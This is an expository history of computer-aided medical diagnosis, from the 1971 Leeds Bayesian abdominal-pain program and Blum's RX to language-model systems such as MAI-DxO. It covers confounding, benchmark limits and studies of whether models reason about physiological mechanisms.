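Programs that learned from patients' records are as old as medical expert systems. F. T. de Dombal's group in Leeds was testing one on a surgical ward in 1971, before Stanford began work on MYCIN. Later programs learned from far more data and covered far more of medicine, but they still depended on medical knowledge, because doctors labelled the images and wrote much of the text that the programs learned from.

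### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The Leeds program chose among seven explanations for sudden abdominal pain, including appendicitis, inflammation of the gall bladder and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause. It applied Bayes's rule, treated findings as independent, and used frequencies counted from the findings of earlier patients whose final diagnosis was known.

The group studied 304 emergency patients over eleven months. A registrar (a middle-grade doctor) took each patient's history and examined them, and the group ran the program on these findings. The doctors treating the patient did not see the program's answer. An operation usually established the true diagnosis.

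| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor on the case | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The senior doctors had an advantage over the program because they often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer. They still recognised only 75 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis 27 times. Surgeons operated on more than 20 patients who did not need surgery. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases and mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis six times.

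Abdominal pain suited the method because the seven categories covered more than 97% of the patients. The program did not need a model of how an appendix becomes inflamed. Its builders used their medical knowledge to choose the diseases and the questions. When the group replaced the counted frequencies with clinicians' estimates, the program became less accurate, which is some evidence that records were a better source of frequencies than expert judgement.

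Other hospitals generally did not match the Leeds result, partly because their mix of patients was different. Leeds had 85 patients with appendicitis and 149 with non-specific pain. If a patient has one of these two conditions, and the patient's findings are three times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, the probability of appendicitis is 63% in Leeds. It is 38% in a hospital with five cases of non-specific pain for every case of appendicitis.

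A hospital can correct for differences in how common each disease is by counting its own diagnoses. Differences in how doctors examine patients are harder to correct. If surgeons in another city record tenderness only when it is severe, the Leeds frequencies for tenderness are wrong there, even if the patients are alike.

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested such a system in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The doctors' first diagnoses were right in about 46% of cases before the computer arrived and 65% after. This comparison can't separate the effect of the computer from that of the standard forms that came with it, which may have made the doctors examine patients more carefully. But none of the causal programs had a trial nearly as large.

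### RX: looking for causes in records

The Leeds program learned which findings go with which diseases. Robert Blum, a physician and computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program to learn causes. His program, RX, searched a database that recorded patients' treatment and test results over many visits. It worked in four steps:

1. A discovery module looked for pairs of measurements in which a change in one tended to follow a change in the other, and ranked the pairs.
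2. A study module consulted a small knowledge base of medicine and statistics for other factors that might explain the link. It then designed a study that allowed for them.
3. A standard statistics package ran the study.
4. RX added the result to its knowledge base, where it could help in designing later studies.

One of its results was that prednisone, a steroid drug, raises cholesterol. The second step was essential here because of a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Nephrotic syndrome, the kidney disease that Kuipers and Kassirer simulated, raises cholesterol by itself, and doctors often treat it with prednisone.

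Suppose a database contains 200 patients, half of them with nephrotic syndrome. These numbers are invented:

| | Taking prednisone | High cholesterol | Not taking it | High cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nephrotic syndrome | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| No nephrotic syndrome | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All patients | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

In the bottom row, high cholesterol is 40 percentage points more common in patients on prednisone than in those not taking it. In each row above it, the difference is only 10 points. Most of the apparent effect comes from the kidney disease, because the patients on prednisone are mostly the ones who have it.

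The standard correction works out what would happen if every patient took the drug, and then if none did. Writing H for high cholesterol, T for the treatment and *s* for whether the patient has the kidney disease,

$$P(H \mid \text{do}(T)) = \sum_s P(H \mid T, s)\,P(s)$$

The "do" marks a treatment imposed on all the patients rather than chosen by their doctors. The result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55% with the drug and 45% without it, which gives the correct difference of 10 points.

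The arithmetic is easy once someone has identified the confounder. The records alone do not identify it, because they show that the drug, the disease and high cholesterol occur together but not which causes which. RX got that information from its knowledge base, and it couldn't correct for anything the database had not recorded. Blum and Wiederhold wrote in *RX* that deriving causes reliably had proved quite difficult. Their reasons included strong biases, missing data and the complexity of diseases over time.

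### What changed after 1990

In the 1980s few hospitals had records that a program could use. Fewer than 10% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic record system in 2008, but more than 80% did by 2015, after the federal government began paying them to install one. Computing became cheap over the same period, and graphics chips, originally developed for video games, were well suited to the arithmetic of machine learning.

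The learning methods also changed. The Leeds group had to decide which findings to count, but the builders of a neural network do not have to specify any findings or links. The network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its builders give it an example, measure how far its answer is from the right one, and shift each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough examples, the network has learned a method for getting from the input to the answer, though usually not one that a doctor could read.

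Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers, gave researchers a common target. Ranking programs by their number of correct answers made progress easy to measure, but the scores did not reflect whether a program explained the mechanism correctly. ABEL's careful explanation of a normal pH would raise its score only if it also led to more correct diagnoses.

The turn to learning from data began with images. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford trained a neural network on 129,450 pictures of skin covering about 2,000 diseases. On biopsy-proven cases it distinguished cancers from harmless growths about as well as 21 dermatologists. The network had no description of how a cancer grows, but it still relied on dermatologists, who had classified the diseases and many of the pictures.

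Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, then extended the approach to whole cases. In December 2022 Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google reported that one such model correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. It did much better than any earlier program, and it had no disease profiles, certainty factors or Bayesian network.

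### Whether learning moved the cost

The usual explanation for the success of learning is that it requires less work from experts. The Pittsburgh volunteers spent two to four weeks reading for each disease profile, and the five-hundredth profile took as much work as the first. Hospitals already collect records while treating patients, and once a learning method works, more data improves it without a specialist having to write anything. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited use of older probabilistic systems such as Pathfinder largely to the work of getting experts to supply the probabilities.

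The explanation fits abdominal pain and skin images well but rare diseases badly. If a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, a million patient records contain about ten cases, too few to learn how often each of its findings occurs. Language models largely avoid this shortage because doctors have published textbook chapters and case reports on thousands of rare diseases. The models therefore rely on the same kind of literature that Myers's group read. People had already done the laborious work of observing the patients and writing up what they saw, and the models could reuse that work without a volunteer condensing it by hand.

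Interacting diseases pose a similar problem. Two unrelated diseases that each affect 1 person in 1,000 occur together in about one person in a million. No learning method can determine from one patient how the two diseases combine, let alone how the result depends on their severity. However, doctors most often see interactions between a disease and its usual treatment or its complications, and records of these are plentiful. Learning therefore handles the common cases of the problem that had motivated causal models, but rare combinations still require either a known mechanism or a case report that happens to describe them.

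Moving a program between hospitals remained difficult. John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, this helped them predict the diagnosis without using the appearance of the lungs. By contrast, the Leeds program had a table of frequencies that a new hospital could inspect and replace.

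Confounding is the most serious difficulty, because more data does not reduce it. With two million patients instead of 200, the prednisone example would still show a misleading difference of 40 points, only estimated more precisely. In a well-known case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, programs trained in the 1990s on the records of pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

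Confounding matters less for diagnosing a disease than for choosing a treatment. Regardless of prednisone's effects, a doctor who sees that a patient takes it can reasonably suspect nephrotic syndrome, because the drug is used to treat that disease. This may partly explain why learning from data succeeded first in diagnosis, and why accuracy on diagnostic benchmarks is weak evidence that a model represents causes correctly.

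### Diagnostic AI in 2026

The strongest published results come from Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced them in October, together with a paper in *Science*. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

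The hard cases were 304 of the hospital exercises in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the series that the Pittsburgh group had used to test INTERNIST-1. The test does not hand over the whole case at once. As Nori and colleagues designed it in 2025, it goes as follows:

1. The physician or the AI system receives two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions or order tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what they request.
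3. If they order a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result that is consistent with the case.
4. When they commit to a diagnosis, another language model scores it from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the treatment would be much the same.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave the diagnosis away.

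In the 2025 version of MAI-DxO, a single language model played five doctors who debated each step. One kept a list of the three most likely diseases with their probabilities, a second chose the tests that would best separate them, and a third looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watched costs, and a fifth checked for errors. Earlier programs such as Pathfinder, which Eric Horvitz also worked on, had already updated probabilities and chosen the most informative test, but unlike Pathfinder, MAI-DxO did not need an expert to supply 14,000 probabilities.

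One of the cases was a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. The language model o3, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

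Most of the system's ability nonetheless came from the language model inside it. In the 2025 test, o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases and the panel in 81.9%, although the panel's tests cost 40% less. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on the *Science* paper, describes the same pattern in the newer results. It also says the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of American emergency visits.

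The gap between 83% and 36% is far too large for scoring details to explain. But the physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not compare the system with specialist teams, and that simulated cases cannot show whether patients would do better. Nori and colleagues pointed out that none of the patients in the hard cases was healthy, so the test could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

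Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of 76 real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, a difference of nine patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one case in which the model correctly suggested that the patient's history of lupus explained the illness, because lupus can inflame the heart. The model received only text. It also worked alone, so the study did not test whether doctors do better with its help.

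Many researchers want harder tests of medical AI. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports a call in *Nature Medicine* for standard tests built around clinical tasks, on the grounds that existing benchmarks miss the complexity of real care. None of the published scores separates patients whose diseases interact from other patients, so the scores don't show how well the systems handle the problem ABEL addressed.

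### Counterfactual diagnosis

While most of the field pursued accuracy through larger models, a few researchers returned to causal reasoning. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Jonathan Richens, Ciarán Lee and Saurabh Johri of the British company Babylon Health argued that programs had been wrong to rank diseases by how probable they were. A doctor wants to find the disease that is causing the patient's symptoms, which may not be the one the patient most probably has.

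Suppose a finding has only two possible causes, a common disease that rarely produces it and a rare disease that usually does. The diseases occur independently and their effects combine by the noisy-OR rule:

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who have it | 60% | 4% |
| Chance that it causes the finding | 4% | 90% |
| Probability of the disease, given the finding | 76% | 61% |
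| Chance that curing it would remove the finding | 39% | 59% |

The third row is what an ordinary Bayesian network computes, and it puts the common disease first. Most of that 76% only reflects how many patients have the disease anyway. The last row answers a counterfactual question, which asks what would have been different if one fact had been changed. It puts the rare disease first, and that is the more useful answer for a doctor who wants to treat the finding. (In the remaining 2% of cases both diseases are causing it, so curing one would not be enough.)

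Richens and colleagues compared the ordinary and counterfactual rankings on 1,671 written cases, using the same network and probabilities for both. The ordinary ranking was right in 72.5% of cases and the counterfactual ranking in 77.3%, with the largest improvement for rare diseases. The 44 doctors who worked through some of the cases averaged 71.4%.

This is good evidence that asking a causal question can improve a diagnosis without any new medical data. But it does not address the argument from interacting diseases, because the network used noisy-OR and so could not represent a disease that cancels another's effect. The system's builders still had to supply the network, and language models soon offered much broader coverage without one.

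### Whether language models follow mechanisms

Medical text explains many mechanisms, such as how diarrhoea lowers potassium. A model trained on thousands of these explanations might have learned the physiology that Patil wrote into ABEL by hand, or it might have learned only which words and findings occur together. Accuracy on ordinary cases does not distinguish the two, because both lead to the same answer.

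Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" is one way to test for the difference. Its three rungs are association, intervention (what happens if one changes something) and counterfactuals. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025) uses the ladder to study how language models interpret laboratory results, and describes their causal reasoning in medicine as underexplored.

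Mohan and Karaletsos (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, wrote questions whose answers a model could not have memorised. They started with a database that describes how drugs work as chains of steps from drug to disease, then altered the chains. In some questions a step failed in certain patients, in others it worked in reverse, and in others a new step connected the drug to a disease it does not normally treat. For example, an invented link allowed acamprosate, a drug for alcohol dependence, to treat high blood pressure. The model had to work out whether the drug would help after the change. Other questions changed something irrelevant, to catch models that reacted to the wording alone.

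The models reproduced the ordinary mechanisms well. When GPT-4o described how a drug treats a named disease, about 90% of the connections it gave ran in the same direction as those in the database. The altered chains were harder. All five models in the main test did better when the question included the original mechanism than when they had to recall it. They also did much worse on changes deep in the chain than on changes to the first step, where the question names the drug directly. A model that simply traced the chain should be able to handle a change at any point, though a longer chain gives it more chances to make a mistake.

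Liang and Chen (2026), in *Physiology as Topology*, tested a hybrid of learned and hand-written knowledge. Their program, PhysioCircuit, gives each organ its own language model. Experts write the links between organs on "mechanism cards", which state the direction of an effect, how long it takes and the evidence for it. The organs can influence one another only along these links. When a message arrives, the receiving organ's model accepts it, partly accepts it or rejects it, and then revises its forecast:

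$$\text{new forecast} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{own forecast} + \alpha \times \text{forecast given the message}$$

The weight α is zero for a rejected message and is always less than one, so a single message cannot fully replace the organ's own forecast.

In one example, a patient whose gall bladder has been removed develops bile reflux. The stomach gets worse while the intestine absorbs fat better. If the researchers delete the card that links bile reflux to stomach injury, the program predicts that the stomach will recover, with everything else unchanged.

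They made many such changes and checked whether the right organ responded in the right direction at the right time. These are the results for the digestive system:

| Links between organs | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Written by experts | 92.7% |
| Every organ linked to every other | 71.3% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Experts' links reversed | 27.9% |
| None: one language model, with the change described in words | 35.4% |

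The last row suggests that the language model did not apply the physiology reliably by itself, since it scored little better than a program with random links. But its task was somewhat different, because it had to interpret a description of the change, while the other versions had the change made for them. The research team had also written the rules that produced the expected answers. When three independent clinicians judged the same 78 pairs of cases, a majority agreed on an answer for only 78% of the pairs. PhysioCircuit matched the clinicians on 92% of those, so its high score does not depend only on the team's rules.

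The hybrid also forecast better than the single model, correctly predicting whether each organ would improve, stay stable or worsen in 91.3% of digestive cases, compared with 82.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from patients whose organs were changing in different directions, while the gain in simple cases was about one percentage point. This fits the argument from interacting diseases, but the cases were synthetic and generated from explicit physiological rules, which favours a program with explicit links.

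Those who think language models have absorbed mechanisms can point out that the models diagnose difficult cases from every part of medicine, describe known drug mechanisms correctly, and do well on many altered ones. It would be surprising if a store of word associations could do all this. The models in both mechanism tests were also weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the failures may already be less common.

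The evidence for the opposing view is that the models did worst when a step was hidden in the middle of a chain or a familiar mechanism had changed, which are cases where remembered associations stop being useful. A correct written explanation does not settle the matter, because a model can identify a disease in some other way and then reproduce a textbook account of it. The studies of experienced doctors suggested that people can do the same.

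The models have evidently learned a great deal about mechanisms, but the tests so far give little reason to trust them to apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar combination of causes. PhysioCircuit suggests that supplying the missing structure may not take much writing. Its digestive system needed only 12 cards, because the language model already contained most of the medical knowledge. But the cards cover only three organs, and they give the direction and delay of each effect, not its size. If two links affect the same organ in opposite directions, the language model has to estimate which effect is stronger, whereas ABEL would have added up the milliequivalents.
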